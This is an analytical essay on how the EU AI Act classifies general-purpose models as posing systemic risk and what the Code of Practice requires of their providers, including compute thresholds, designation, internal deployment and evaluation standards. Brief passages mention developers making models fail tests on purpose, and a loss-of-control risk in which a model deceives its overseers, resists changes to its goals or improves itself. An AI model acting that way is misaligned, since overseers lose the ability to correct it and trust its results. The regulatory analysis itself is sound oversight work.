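A developer knows roughly how much compute a model will take before training it. Erben and colleagues estimate that the final configuration is settled between a few days and two weeks before the main training run, which then lasts two to six months. A regulator that asks about compute can therefore learn about a model months before its capabilities can be tested.

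Compute is also easy to check, because the AI Office needs only a few figures to repeat the provider's calculation. Erben and colleagues would treat a more than tenfold gap between the estimates based on architecture and hardware as evidence that something is wrong. Cloud companies hold billing and performance records that could confirm the size of a training run without revealing the model's design. But about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and some developers belong to the same company as their cloud provider, so this check would depend on cooperation from abroad.

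Training compute is also harder to manipulate than a test score. A developer can deliberately make a capable model fail a test, but cutting training compute to stay under a threshold generally produces a worse model. Companies have also tended to use efficiency gains to train larger models rather than to spend less, which keeps the leading models above the threshold. The counting rules still have loopholes, such as the exemption for public synthetic data, and a company could lie about how much compute it used.

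Finally, compute costs money, so the threshold mostly spares small companies and universities. Epoch cites comments from Anthropic that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. This protection weakens as chips improve. If a dollar buys 1.3 times more computation each year, as Epoch projects, 10^25 FLOP costs less than half what it did three years earlier.

Defenders of the threshold treat it as a first filter that picks out models worth a closer look, so they do not need to show that compute measures danger. The Commission can designate a capable model that falls below the threshold, and a provider can contest the presumption for a weak model above it. I find this a persuasive reason to start with compute but a weaker reason to rely on it alone, because compute becomes the only filter if the Commission rarely uses its power to designate.

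Part of the disagreement is about what the threshold is for. If it is meant to give regulators an early look at the frontier, it should rise as training runs grow, and it matters less that older capabilities can be reached with less compute. A threshold meant to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability should fall as algorithms improve. Erben and colleagues choose the frontier, and the Act's definition supports them, since it refers to "the most advanced" models. They expect other rules to deal with capabilities that have spread, and point out that society may build up defences in the meantime. But a model can be good enough to help someone make a biological weapon without being among the most advanced.

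### Capability tests as an alternative

From September 2024 to June 2025, the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, had 15 outside experts study how to classify models. The European Commission (2025) announced their six reports in October 2025. The reports give the experts' views, which the Commission has not adopted as its own.

The most developed alternative to compute is a test of general ability. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, start from the observation that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. They use principal component analysis, a statistical technique that finds the weighted sum of scores along which models differ most, and treat that sum as a measure of general capability. With four benchmarks and data on more than 30 models, they get a formula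 that can be written as

S = 2.60K + 3.27G + 2.30M + 1.98H − 5.25

S is the capability score, and the other letters are the model's results on the four benchmarks, each a number between 0 and 1. K is the result on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, and G is the result on GPQA-diamond, a set of science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour. M is the result on MATH-level-5, a set of hard mathematics problems, and H is the result on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks.

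The regulator then chooses a reference model at the border of the category. Hobbhahn and colleagues use OpenAI's GPT-4o as an example, which gives a cut-off of 0.99. A model that got 70%, 50%, 60% and 90% on the four benchmarks would score 1.37 overall, so it would count as having high-impact capabilities.

To save money, they suggest running the cheap tests first. A model that scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro would be ruled out, and the next stage would apply cutoffs on GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5. Only models that passed both stages would take the expensive tests, in which a model completes longer programming jobs on its own. The cutoffs are illustrative.

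This test would cover efficient and distilled models however their developers trained them. Its main weakness is that developers could make their models underperform on purpose. Hobbhahn and colleagues would specify the testing procedure in detail, forbid training on the test questions, and use the regulator's result if the regulator got substantially better performance with the same methods. They also expect commercial pressure to help, since a poor score puts off customers. That seems right for a company that sells its model on its abilities, but less so for one that could advertise results from other tests.

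The test would also age quickly. A model with perfect results on all four benchmarks scores only 4.90, so the formula cannot distinguish between the best models once they have all mastered the questions. Hobbhahn and colleagues suspected in 2025 that the best models had already mastered HumanEval. Using GPT-4o, which dates from May 2024, as a reference model today would cover so many newer models that the test would again be over-inclusive. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the benchmarks and the cut-off every six months.

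Two of the other reports cover factors that neither compute nor general ability captures. The Joint Research Centre's *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* proposes a way to measure how widely people use a model, because some harms, such as those from biased answers, become systemic through wide use. A report on safety benchmarks in the same collection recommends saving the most expensive safety tests for models that pass a capability threshold or that developers intend for high-risk fields.

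### Changing the threshold by delegated act

The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. Under Article 51(3), it "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds and to supplement benchmarks and indicators, when necessary to reflect the state of the art. A delegated act is a measure the Commission adopts under a power that Parliament and the Council have given it in the law. Under Article 97, either of them can block the act by objecting within three months, a period they can extend by another three.

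The word "shall" makes this a duty, but "when necessary" leaves the Commission to judge the timing. The Commission could also either raise or lower the threshold. Article 51(3) gives algorithmic improvements and increased hardware efficiency as examples of reasons to act. Better algorithms are an argument for lowering the threshold, because a model needs less compute to reach a given ability, while better hardware is an argument for raising it, because more developers can afford 10^25 FLOP.

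Carey objects that such thresholds give companies little guidance about what the law will require of them. As a partial remedy, Erben and colleagues suggest that the regulator review the threshold twice a year and publish the range in which it expects future thresholds to fall. Companies could then take that range into account before starting a training run.

The Commission has moved slowly on updating the threshold. In July 2025, Bertuzzi reported that it planned to brief member states on an update that September. In February 2026, an internal document set the Commission's priorities for the year's further rules under the Act. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the compute threshold among them. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the Commission gave lower priority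 to the criteria for designating systemic-risk models. A review of the threshold could lead to the exclusion of outdated models above it, but designating capable models below it depends on those criteria.

By April 2026 the European Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and governments had asked it to. The Commission's text of Article 51, consolidated as of 27 July 2026, keeps the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and no delegated act appears to have changed it since. An act adopted in December 2026 would normally take effect in March 2027 at the earliest because of the three-month objection period.

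## Notification, rebuttal and designation by the Commission

While the threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP, the Commission can correct misclassifications only one model at a time, either by accepting a provider's argument that its model should be an exception or by designating a model as posing systemic risk. Article 52 sets out the procedure for both, starting with the provider's duty to notify the Commission of the model.

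### Notifying the Commission

Article 52 of the AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition for high-impact capabilities, or of it becoming known that the model will meet it. In practice, the two weeks usually start when the provider learns that the model will meet the condition, because the Commission expects providers, under its guidelines, to estimate total training compute before training starts. If a company decides on 1 March to train a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP starting in April, its notification is due by 15 March, before there is a model to test.

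In a short notification, the provider gives its estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explains how it arrived at the estimate. If the provider has signed the Code, notifying also starts the period for confirming its Framework.

The Act requires early notification so that the AI Office can anticipate new models and providers can start talking to it, according to Recital 112 as reproduced on the law firm Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* page. The recital describes early notice as especially important for open-source releases, because safeguards are harder to add once the weights are public.

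In its general FAQ on the Act, the European Commission says it does not expect providers of models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP to notify it or to meet the safety and security duties unless it has designated their model. Even a frontier model trained as efficiently as DeepSeek's R1 would therefore enter the category only if the Commission designated it.

If a provider fails to give a required notification, the Commission can designate the model when it finds out and can fine the provider. The provider's duties count from the day the model met the condition, so waiting does not delay them.

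### Arguing that a model is an exception

When a provider notifies the Commission, it can argue that, because of "its specific characteristics", its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk. The guidelines put the burden of proof on the provider and describe two lines of argument.

The more promising argument for rebuttal is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. Systemic risks are by definition specific to those capabilities, so a model without them cannot present any. The provider should submit whatever it knows about the model's abilities, including benchmark results. If training has not finished, the provider can submit forecasts, for example from scaling analyses, which predict a large model's scores from those of smaller ones. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe the model's architecture, number of parameters, training data and techniques, kinds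 of input and output, the tools it will use and how much text it can take in at once.

The provider's arguments must be strong enough to call the presumption "manifestly" into question. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, so rebuttal is easier for a provider at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP than for one at 2 × 10^26. The first provider would have a plausible case for an exception if it had trained its model mainly on text in a few less common languages and the model scored far below the leading models on general tests. A provider with the same scores at 2 × 10^26 FLOP would first have to explain what that much compute had achieved.

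The other argument is that the model has high-impact capabilities but still presents no systemic risk. This seems unlikely to succeed often, because the guidelines rule out the most natural version of it, which relies on safeguards such as training the model to refuse questions about weapons. In the FAQ's terms, a model with good safeguards still presents systemic risk, though perhaps an acceptable one. The safeguards count later, when the provider has to show that it has mitigated the risk.

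This rule is sensible because if safeguards could take a model out of the category, its provider would no longer have to test whether they worked.

The timing of the comparison is less satisfactory, because the guidelines' test is whether the model is among the most advanced "at the time of notification". A company that notifies before training must therefore compare a model it will finish in, say, six months with today's best models, which makes the future model look more advanced than it will be on release. The FAQ reduces this problem by allowing the Commission to consider later information and set conditions for reassessing the case.

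Article 52 also contains no express procedure for removing a model from the systemic-risk category if it has fallen behind the most advanced models since its provider notified the Commission. The right to request reassessment, described below, covers only models that the Commission has designated. The provider could send new evidence and hope that the Commission considers it.

### What happens after the Commission decides

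Before rejecting a provider's arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. The Commission must also give reasons for the final decision. Article 52 sets no deadline for these steps.

The extra duties apply while the Commission considers the provider's arguments. If the Commission rejects them, it confirms that the model has been in the category since the model met the condition. If it accepts them, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision, which is not retroactive. A provider that expects the Commission to accept its arguments should therefore still prepare to comply, especially if it plans to release the model soon.

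After the Commission accepts a rebuttal, the provider must notify it again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if the decision proves to have rested on incomplete or misleading information. The Commission may then reverse its decision. More training after release could be such a change, since it can make a weak model much better. The Commission can also designate a model whose rebuttal it has accepted.

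### Designation and alerts from the scientific panel

Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission can decide to put a general-purpose model in the systemic-risk category if the model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent to" those of a model with high-impact capabilities. It can do so on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. The category's duties begin when the provider learns of the decision.

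Article 90 lets the panel send an alert when it suspects that a model either poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the category. The alert must give reasons, describe the facts and name a contact at the provider. The Commission must inform the AI Board before using its investigative powers in response, and it does not have to designate the model.

Article 52(4) refers only to alerts about a concrete risk. This is odd, because alerts that a model meets the conditions for the category would seem to fit better, and recital 113 describes alerts as a way to draw the AI Office's attention to such models. The slip probably makes little difference, because the Commission can designate on its own initiative and so could act on either kind of alert.

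### The Annex XIII criteria

Annex XIII lists seven criteria that the Commission must take into account when it decides whether a model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to high-impact capabilities. The annex does not weight the criteria, and it sets a numerical threshold only for business users.

- **(a) The number of parameters.** The provider knows this exactly, and anyone can check it for a model with public weights. The Annex does not specify whether to count all parameters or only the active ones, which makes a large difference for mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3.
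- **(b) The quality or size of the data set.** Size is easy to measure in tokens. Quality has no standard unit, but a regulator could have someone train small models on samples of different data sets and compare their scores.
- **(c) Training compute.** The Commission can use FLOP or infer the amount from cost, training time or energy. Meta's 16,384 chips for Llama 3.1 405B, at about 700 watts each for 67 days, would have used roughly 18 gigawatt-hours. Someone who knew only that figure, the type of chip and its utilisation could work back to about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.
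- **(d) Inputs and outputs.** The Commission looks at what the model takes in and produces, such as text, images or, in the Annex's own example, biological sequences. It should also compare the model with the state of the art for that kind of input and output. This requires a separate threshold for each kind, and the Commission does not appear to have set any.
- **(e) Benchmarks and evaluations.** These cover the number of tasks a model can do without more training, how well it learns new ones, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use. A combined benchmark score like the one Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed would cover general ability. For autonomy, the Commission could measure how long a task, in human working time, the model can complete by itself.
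- **(f) Reach among businesses.** The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the internal market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. The provider's customer records would supply the number.
- **(g) Registered end-users.** The provider can count accounts, though some people have several and others use the model without one. The Annex sets no threshold.

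Reaching 10,000 registered business users establishes only that one criterion points towards designation, which is not automatic. This threshold is low in a market with tens of millions of businesses, so many models that nobody considers advanced could pass it. It can also miss widely used models, because nobody has to register to run a model whose weights are public, and a company that uses a model through another firm's cloud service or software may appear only in that firm's records.

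It is less clear whether reach alone is enough for designation. Recital 111 says a model should count as presenting systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". The words "or an impact" in Article 51(1)(b) support the same reading. But Article 3(65) limits systemic risk to risks specific to high-impact capabilities. If the Commission designated a widely used model that lacked such capabilities, its provider could reply that the model had no systemic risks to assess. The Commission would have a stronger case if it based the designation on capabilities and used reach as supporting evidence.

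DeepSeek's R1 shows how such a case might have looked in January 2025 if the rules had applied then. The underlying V3 model had as many parameters and as much training data as a typical leading model. Its compute was probably below the threshold, and its public weights made business users hard to count. The Commission would have had to rely mainly on criterion (e), citing test scores close to those of the best models at the time. That would have been a good argument, but the Commission would have had to decide before stronger models came out.

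The FAQ suggests that the Commission might next designate models that underlie AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions in software or elsewhere. It says that autonomy and tool use can be "decisive" in designating these models. Models with the same training compute can differ greatly in their autonomy and tool use. The Commission can specify and update the designation criteria by delegated act, but it gave that work low priority in 2026.

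### Reassessment and the public list

The provider of a designated model can ask the Commission to reassess it from six months after the designation. The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision, such as the arrival of new rival models that are far more capable. A complaint that the Commission misread the original test results would not qualify, so the provider would have to challenge the decision in the EU courts. If the Commission keeps the designation after a reassessment, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

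Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. It sets no date for the first version.

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published the list of models with systemic risk or announced any designation. No accepted rebuttals or qualified alerts are known either, but this is weaker evidence that there have been none, because Article 52 does not require the Commission to publish them.

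The systemic-risk category has members even though the list is missing. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026), a lawyer who represents providers reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models. The Office evidently has a working view of which companies those are.

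Without a published list, outsiders have to guess which models are systemic-risk models. This matters to a company that heavily retrains someone else's model, because its legal duties depend on whether the original was a systemic-risk model.

### Could the Commission designate a biology model?

ESM3 is a family of AI models for designing proteins. A user can supply part of a protein's sequence, its three-dimensional structure or keywords for its function, and the model fills in the rest. The largest version has 98 billion parameters and is available only through an online service with safety filters. The smallest has 1.4 billion, and anyone can download it.

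*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) argues that models like ESM3 should have the extra duties for systemic-risk models, but that the present rules offer no clear way to impose them. The paper divides a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judges that ESM3 could make four of them easier: design, learning from tests, building and weaponisation.

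Article 51 applies only to general-purpose models, so the Commission cannot designate any other model, however dangerous. The Act requires general-purpose models to display "significant generality" but does not define the term. Under Recital 98, models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general, which favours including the protein model ESM3. But Recital 99 gives text, audio, images and video as examples and does not mention proteins.

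The Commission's guidelines then narrow the definition. Their rule of thumb requires a model to generate language, or images or video from text, and ESM3 does none of these. The guidelines also give examples of models outside the definition, including ones that only play chess or simulate physical systems. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the narrower definition excludes ESM3 and similar models.

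The conclusion is too strong as a matter of law. The guidelines do not bind the courts. Under an exception in the guidelines that Qureshi and colleagues do not discuss, a model that fails the rule of thumb is still general-purpose if it "exceptionally" shows significant generality and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. Qureshi and colleagues themselves propose that the Commission read the definition more broadly and designate ESM3, which it could not do if the Act ruled the model out.

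Whether ESM3 meets the exception depends on how its tasks are counted. It can predict structures, design new proteins, find a sequence that folds into a given shape and label what a protein does. A biologist would call these distinct tasks, but the Commission could call them all protein modelling. The guidelines slightly strengthen the case that ESM3 meets the exception, because they count some image generators as general-purpose even though these usually have a narrower range than language models. The mention of biological sequences in Annex XIII shows that lawmakers considered biology, but it offers limited support because it would make equal sense for a language model that can also read DNA.

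Qureshi and colleagues put the training compute of the smallest ESM3 at 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, ten times the Commission's rule of thumb for a general-purpose model. But their own figures of 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens give only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP by the usual formula, a fifteenth of the rule of thumb. The higher number probably belongs to the 98-billion-parameter version. If so, the downloadable model that worries them most meets neither the compute nor the language part of the rule of thumb.

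The Act excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. This could be a further obstacle, at least for the free research version, but the exclusion would be harder to apply to versions the company offers commercially.

The evidence of danger is also limited. Qureshi and colleagues based their judgements on the model's documentation and did not test whether the model helps anyone. They cite other researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk, partly because an attacker still needs materials, skills and a laboratory. Under the Act, the Commission must show that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced general-purpose models, so even a convincing demonstration of danger would not quite meet the requirement.

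The Commission could try to designate ESM3, but doing so seems to carry considerable legal risk. Revising the guidelines first would reduce that risk. Qureshi and colleagues also recommend a revision, and suggest a test that recognises generality within a specialised field. An amendment to the Act could go further by letting the Commission designate dangerous models whether or not they are general-purpose. People who have already downloaded ESM3 would still have their copies after either change.

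### Models used only inside a company

The duties fall on providers that place a model on the EU market. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, regards it as an open question whether the Act also covers a company's internal use of a model. Companies commonly keep their best model for themselves, at least for a time. Pistillo notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. He is most concerned about AI research, where a company uses one model to help build a more capable one.

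On the narrow reading, the Act does not cover models that a company uses only internally. Article 2(1)(a) applies to companies "placing on the market" a model, which means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of business, and a company does not ordinarily supply something to itself. For AI systems, the same provision also covers "putting into service", which includes a company's own use, but lawmakers left those words out for models.

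The broad reading relies on recital 97. If a company builds its model into its own system and puts the system into service, the recital treats the model as placed on the market. Employees almost always use a model through a system with an interface, tools and permissions. The recital exempts some purely internal uses, but it also says that systemic-risk models "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".

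Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) defends the broad reading, except for models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. It interprets that exception narrowly, by analogy with EU chemicals law, which separates small-scale laboratory science from research aimed at products. A model built purely to study how neural networks work might qualify for it, but a model that writes code for the company's next commercial model would not.

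The Commission leans towards the broad reading without fully adopting it. Its guidelines count internal use of a model as placing it on the market if the use is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. The FAQ says this applies "at least" in those cases, so other internal uses may also count. A company that uses an unreleased model to write most of the code for its public products could well meet the first condition already.

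The broad reading fits the purpose of the Act better, since a stolen or uncontrolled model can do harm whether or not it has customers. Its weakness is that it relies mainly on a sentence in recital 97. Courts can use recitals to interpret the articles, but not to create duties that the articles do not contain, so a provider would have a serious argument against a fine based on that recital alone.

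The dispute matters less for a company that has already released a version of the model in Europe, because the Commission regards an improved version from the same pre-training run as part of a model already on the market, even if that version stays inside the company. It matters more for a model from a new run, particularly if the company uses it only outside the EU. Apollo Research suggests that the Act could apply if such a system's output reaches European staff, but the provision on output covers AI systems, while the duties in Article 55 concern models.

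A limited release is easier to classify. Supplying a model to a single business customer in the EU is enough to place it on the market, even if the public cannot use it. If only selected organisations outside the EU can use a model, the Commission may have to rely on the company's cooperation. *EU engages 'closely' with frontier models on cyber risk, digital chief says* (Newman, 2026) reported in May 2026 that the Commission had been in talks to obtain access to Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted-release Anthropic model that may be able to find software vulnerabilities autonomously. The Commission had no power to demand access to models until August.

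## What a developer's Framework must contain and how it assesses risk

Once a model is in the systemic-risk category, its provider has to find out what harm the model could cause. Four of the Code's ten commitments set out most of the method. They cover the Framework (Commitment 1), identifying and analysing risks (Commitments 2 and 3) and responsibility within the company (Commitment 8).

### What goes into the Framework

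One Framework covers all of a company's systemic-risk models, and it must be state-of-the-art. The chapter's glossary, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, defines this as going beyond the practices that providers already accept as best, so copying what most rivals do would not formally meet the requirement.

Besides a general description of the company's methods, Measure 1.1 requires the Framework to cover:

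- the trigger points at which the company will run extra tests on a model, and the reasons for choosing them;
- the criteria by which it will judge whether a risk is acceptable, including its risk tiers;
- in outline, the safeguards it would need once a model reaches each tier;
- forecasts of when its models will pass the next tier;
- whether outsiders, including governments, influence the decision to go ahead with a model, and by what process;
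- who is responsible for managing systemic risk;
- how the company updates the Framework and approves new versions.

For every risk that has tiers, the company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. For example, a company whose best model has reached the second of four tiers for cyber offence might estimate a 20% chance of exceeding that tier within six months and a 60% chance within a year. It may give a range of dates instead. The company must explain its assumptions and uncertainties, and it may use surveys or estimates made with other providers. From the forecast, the company and the AI Office can see how long the company has to build the next set of safeguards.

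### Deadlines and yearly reviews

A signatory must confirm its Framework no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. A Framework is confirmed once everyone whose approval the company's own rules require has approved it.

The company in the earlier example, which notified the Commission on 15 March, has until 12 April, about when training starts, to confirm its Framework. The other deadline, two weeks before release, matters only if the release comes less than six weeks after the notification. If the company plans to release the model on 1 October, that deadline is 17 September and makes no difference. For a release on 20 April, it would have to confirm the Framework by 6 April. Such a short gap should be rare, but it could arise if a company notifies late.

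The AI Office gets access to the unredacted Framework within five business days of confirmation, and the same applies to every update.

The company must review the Framework at least every 12 months, counting from the model's release, and sooner if it has reason to think that the Framework has become inadequate or is no longer being followed. Such reasons could include a new way of building models, a safeguard that has stopped working, or a serious incident with another company's similar model. The review covers whether the Framework suits the company's models now and over the next 12 months, and whether the company has followed it. The company must record each departure and the reason for it, and make a plan if it sees a risk of further departures.

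Every new version of the Framework needs a number, a date and a changelog explaining what the company changed and why. The Code requires signatories to send the AI Office the Framework and its updates, so the Office can see if a company relaxes a rule. Signatories do not have to send the review, so the Office may have to ask for the review's list of departures from the Framework.

### Light checks during development and a full assessment before release

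Companies test models at two levels of thoroughness. They run the lighter tests at trigger points set out in the Framework, which a company can tie to dates, training compute, stages of development, the number of people with access or the tools the model can use. For example, it might run automated tests each time training compute grows by another 10^25 FLOP, and again before its own staff start using the model. These lighter tests do not have to meet the Code's full standards for evaluations, but if the results are worrying, the company has to look more closely or carry out a full assessment.

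Early checks can reveal a dangerous ability months before release, while the company still has time to improve its security. But the company chooses the trigger points and the tests, and a quick automated test can easily miss something a skilled team would find.

The full assessment has four steps. The company identifies the model's systemic risks, analyses each one, decides whether they are acceptable, and, if they are not, adds safeguards and starts again. It may reuse earlier work that still applies. It must complete the process before placing the model on the market and repeat it when it has reason to doubt its earlier conclusion, and generally every six months for its most capable models.

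This timing makes the dispute over internal use more important. If using a model inside the company counts as placing it on the market, the company has to do the full assessment before that use. Otherwise, it could use the model internally for months with only the lighter checks.

### Identifying the risks

Signatories identify risks in two ways. First, they list the risks that their model could pose, starting from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy, environmental damage, concentration of power and sexual images made without consent. Signatories must also consider past incidents and any relevant information from the AI Office or the scientific panel.

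The company then narrows the list to the risks that fit the Act's definition of systemic risk. It also considers whether the harm could happen quickly, be hard to reverse or be caused by a few people. To help, the Code lists 14 capabilities that can give rise to systemic risk, such as writing cyberattacks or automating AI research, and 10 propensities, which are tendencies such as hallucination or discriminatory bias. A third list covers affordances and other circumstances, such as the model's access to tools and how many people use it.

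The second way requires no search, because the four specified systemic risks are compulsory.

The risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is that a model makes an attack or accident significantly easier to cause or more harmful. This covers every stage from designing a weapon to using it. The cyber offence risk is likewise that a model makes attacks easier or more harmful, but it concerns large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure. Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting what people believe or do, by targeting large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. The Code mentions personalised targeting over many messages, where the people affected cannot reasonably detect it.

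Loss of control means that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Unlike the other risks, it can arise without anyone misusing the model. It could happen if the model deceives its overseers, resists changes to its goals or improves itself.

### The dispute over fundamental rights

Civil-society groups objected that this list sidelines fundamental rights. The dispute was sharpest in March 2025, when the third draft of the Code listed risks such as discrimination as optional. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) pointed out that the Act's definition of systemic risk expressly includes fundamental rights, and that recital 110 mentions harmful bias and privacy. In a note quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Human rights are universal, not optional*, the drafters explained that they had made risk tiers mandatory only for the selected risks.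 Civil-society organisations also warned, in a joint letter published by CDT (2025), that outside evaluators would examine only the risks that the provider had identified.

*Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen, raised a deeper objection, that the drafters had confused the criteria for choosing models with the risks those models pose. A model may enter the category because it is unusually capable but still do harm in ways that have little to do with its most advanced abilities.

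The final Code no longer calls any of these risks optional. Every signatory must start identifying risks from five types, one of which is risks to fundamental rights, and must draw on examples that include discrimination and privacy. The Code also lists discriminatory bias among the propensities. These requirements are the best reply to the critics, because a signatory that never considered discrimination would break its commitment.

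Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, acknowledge this route but doubt it will achieve much. They expect providers and the AI Office to concentrate on the four specified risks, which in their view contain little about fundamental rights beyond some wording on manipulation.

A systemic risk must be "specific" to high-impact capabilities. Besides the strict and loose readings of this requirement, Hacker and colleagues describe a middle one, which they think prevails, although they would prefer a looser rule. On this reading, a type of harm can already exist with older models, but the most advanced ones must make it significantly more likely or more severe. Help with biological weapons would qualify if new models helped attackers much more than older ones did. If old and new models were about equally biased, discrimination would not qualify,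 however many people it harmed.

A company could therefore consider discrimination in its search, conclude that its new model is no worse than older ones, and assess the risk no further. The Code allows this, as critics say, largely because its drafters could not change the Act's definition. Hacker and colleagues criticise the definition itself, citing older image models that people already use to make fake nude pictures. Other laws cover part of the gap. For instance, the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to assess their effects on fundamental rights.

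The choice of four risks also affects where companies direct their resources. Hugging Face warned in its *EU AI Act* comments on the first draft that heavy work on the drafters' chosen categories could leave too few resources for risks with stronger recent evidence. That concern also applies to the final Code, because the specified risks are the only ones every signatory must analyse in full.

### From a scenario to an estimate

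For each risk it identifies, the company writes one or more scenarios of how the harm could happen. A scenario for cyber offence might involve a moderately skilled criminal group that uses the model to find flaws in hospital software, locks the hospitals' files and demands a ransom.

The company next gathers information that does not depend on its own model, from sources such as incident databases, research papers, expert interviews and comparisons with rival models. It uses this information to decide what to test. For example, if past attackers mostly failed because they couldn't find a flaw, the key test is whether the model can find one.

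The developer then evaluates the model. It could give the model a copy of a hospital network to attack, or run an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model's help. Researchers can also build "model organisms", which are models they train to have a bad trait in order to study it. Some of the testing must be open-ended, to find abilities or behaviour that nobody expected.

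Risk modelling connects the test results to the harm in the scenario. Suppose, using invented figures, that ten criminal groups attempt such an attack each year, and each has a 0.1% chance of success without the model. The chance of at least one success is then about 1% a year. If the evaluations suggest that the model raises each group's chance to 0.5%, the chance of at least one success rises to about 5%. A company therefore needs to know how many people might attempt an attack as well as how much its model helps them.

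Finally, the company estimates how likely and how severe the harm is. If each successful attack would cost €100–300 million, the company could report a 5% annual chance of damage in that range. The Code does not require numbers, so the company may instead describe the risk as "unlikely" with "high" impact, or simply as "moderate".

This flexibility makes sense where nobody has good data, since a precise figure would be mostly guesswork, but it also lets two companies describe the same risk in ways the AI Office cannot compare. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues more broadly that providers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing without having to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. Her description is a little too bleak for signatories, because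 the Code requires them to keep track of key decisions and show them to the AI Office on request, though the Office still has to know what to ask for.

### Standards for evaluations

Appendix 3 sets the standards for evaluations in the full assessment. Results must be accurate within the test itself, which requires large enough samples and keeping test questions out of the training data. They must also be a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test, and other researchers must be able to reproduce them.

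Testers also have to bring out everything the model can do, which the Code calls elicitation. A model may fail a hacking task only because it lacks the right software, has too little time or refuses to try. Testers must be at least as good at getting results from the model as the people who might misuse it in the scenario. If criminals could retrain the model or connect it to hacking tools, testers need to do the same. They must also test the model in conditions that match the products the company expects people to build on it.

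When a company relies on a safeguard to keep a risk acceptable, it must test that safeguard against people trying to break it. The more the decision depends on the safeguard, the more thorough the testing must be.

Evaluation teams need both technical skill and knowledge of the risk. The Code's examples of qualifications include a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, having developed a widely used evaluation method, or three years of work in the field. Where appropriate, teams should have access to the model's internal workings and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They also need enough computing power to repeat tests, and engineers to fix bugs that would make the model look weaker than it is. Under the Code, at least 20 business days of testing time is appropriate for most risks and methods.

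### Independent evaluators

Independent external evaluators must normally test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to the company's own tests. In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, the human-rights group WITNESS describes having criticised the third draft for retreating from third-party evaluation by default. The final Code makes it the default, with two exceptions.

One exception covers models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model. The other applies if the company searched early but could not find anyone qualified, for example after a public call that stayed open for 20 business days. In that case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A company that follows both of the Code's suggested periods needs at least 40 business days, or eight weeks, for the search and the tests. For a release on 1 October, it would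 have to publish the call by early August.

An independent evaluator must not depend on the developer financially, operationally, or through its management. The Code sets no percentage for financial dependence, so it is unclear what share of its income an evaluator may earn from one developer.

On 15 July 2026, the AI Office presented experts from 19 organisations with a draft system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, participants were positive overall but had concerns, and asked for clearer criteria on financial and management independence. The Office says its views may change, so companies still have no settled standard for choosing an evaluator.

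To help monitor the model after release, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the models' written reasoning where it exists. The company may not train on the evaluators' tests without permission or retaliate against evaluators who follow the agreed rules. It normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

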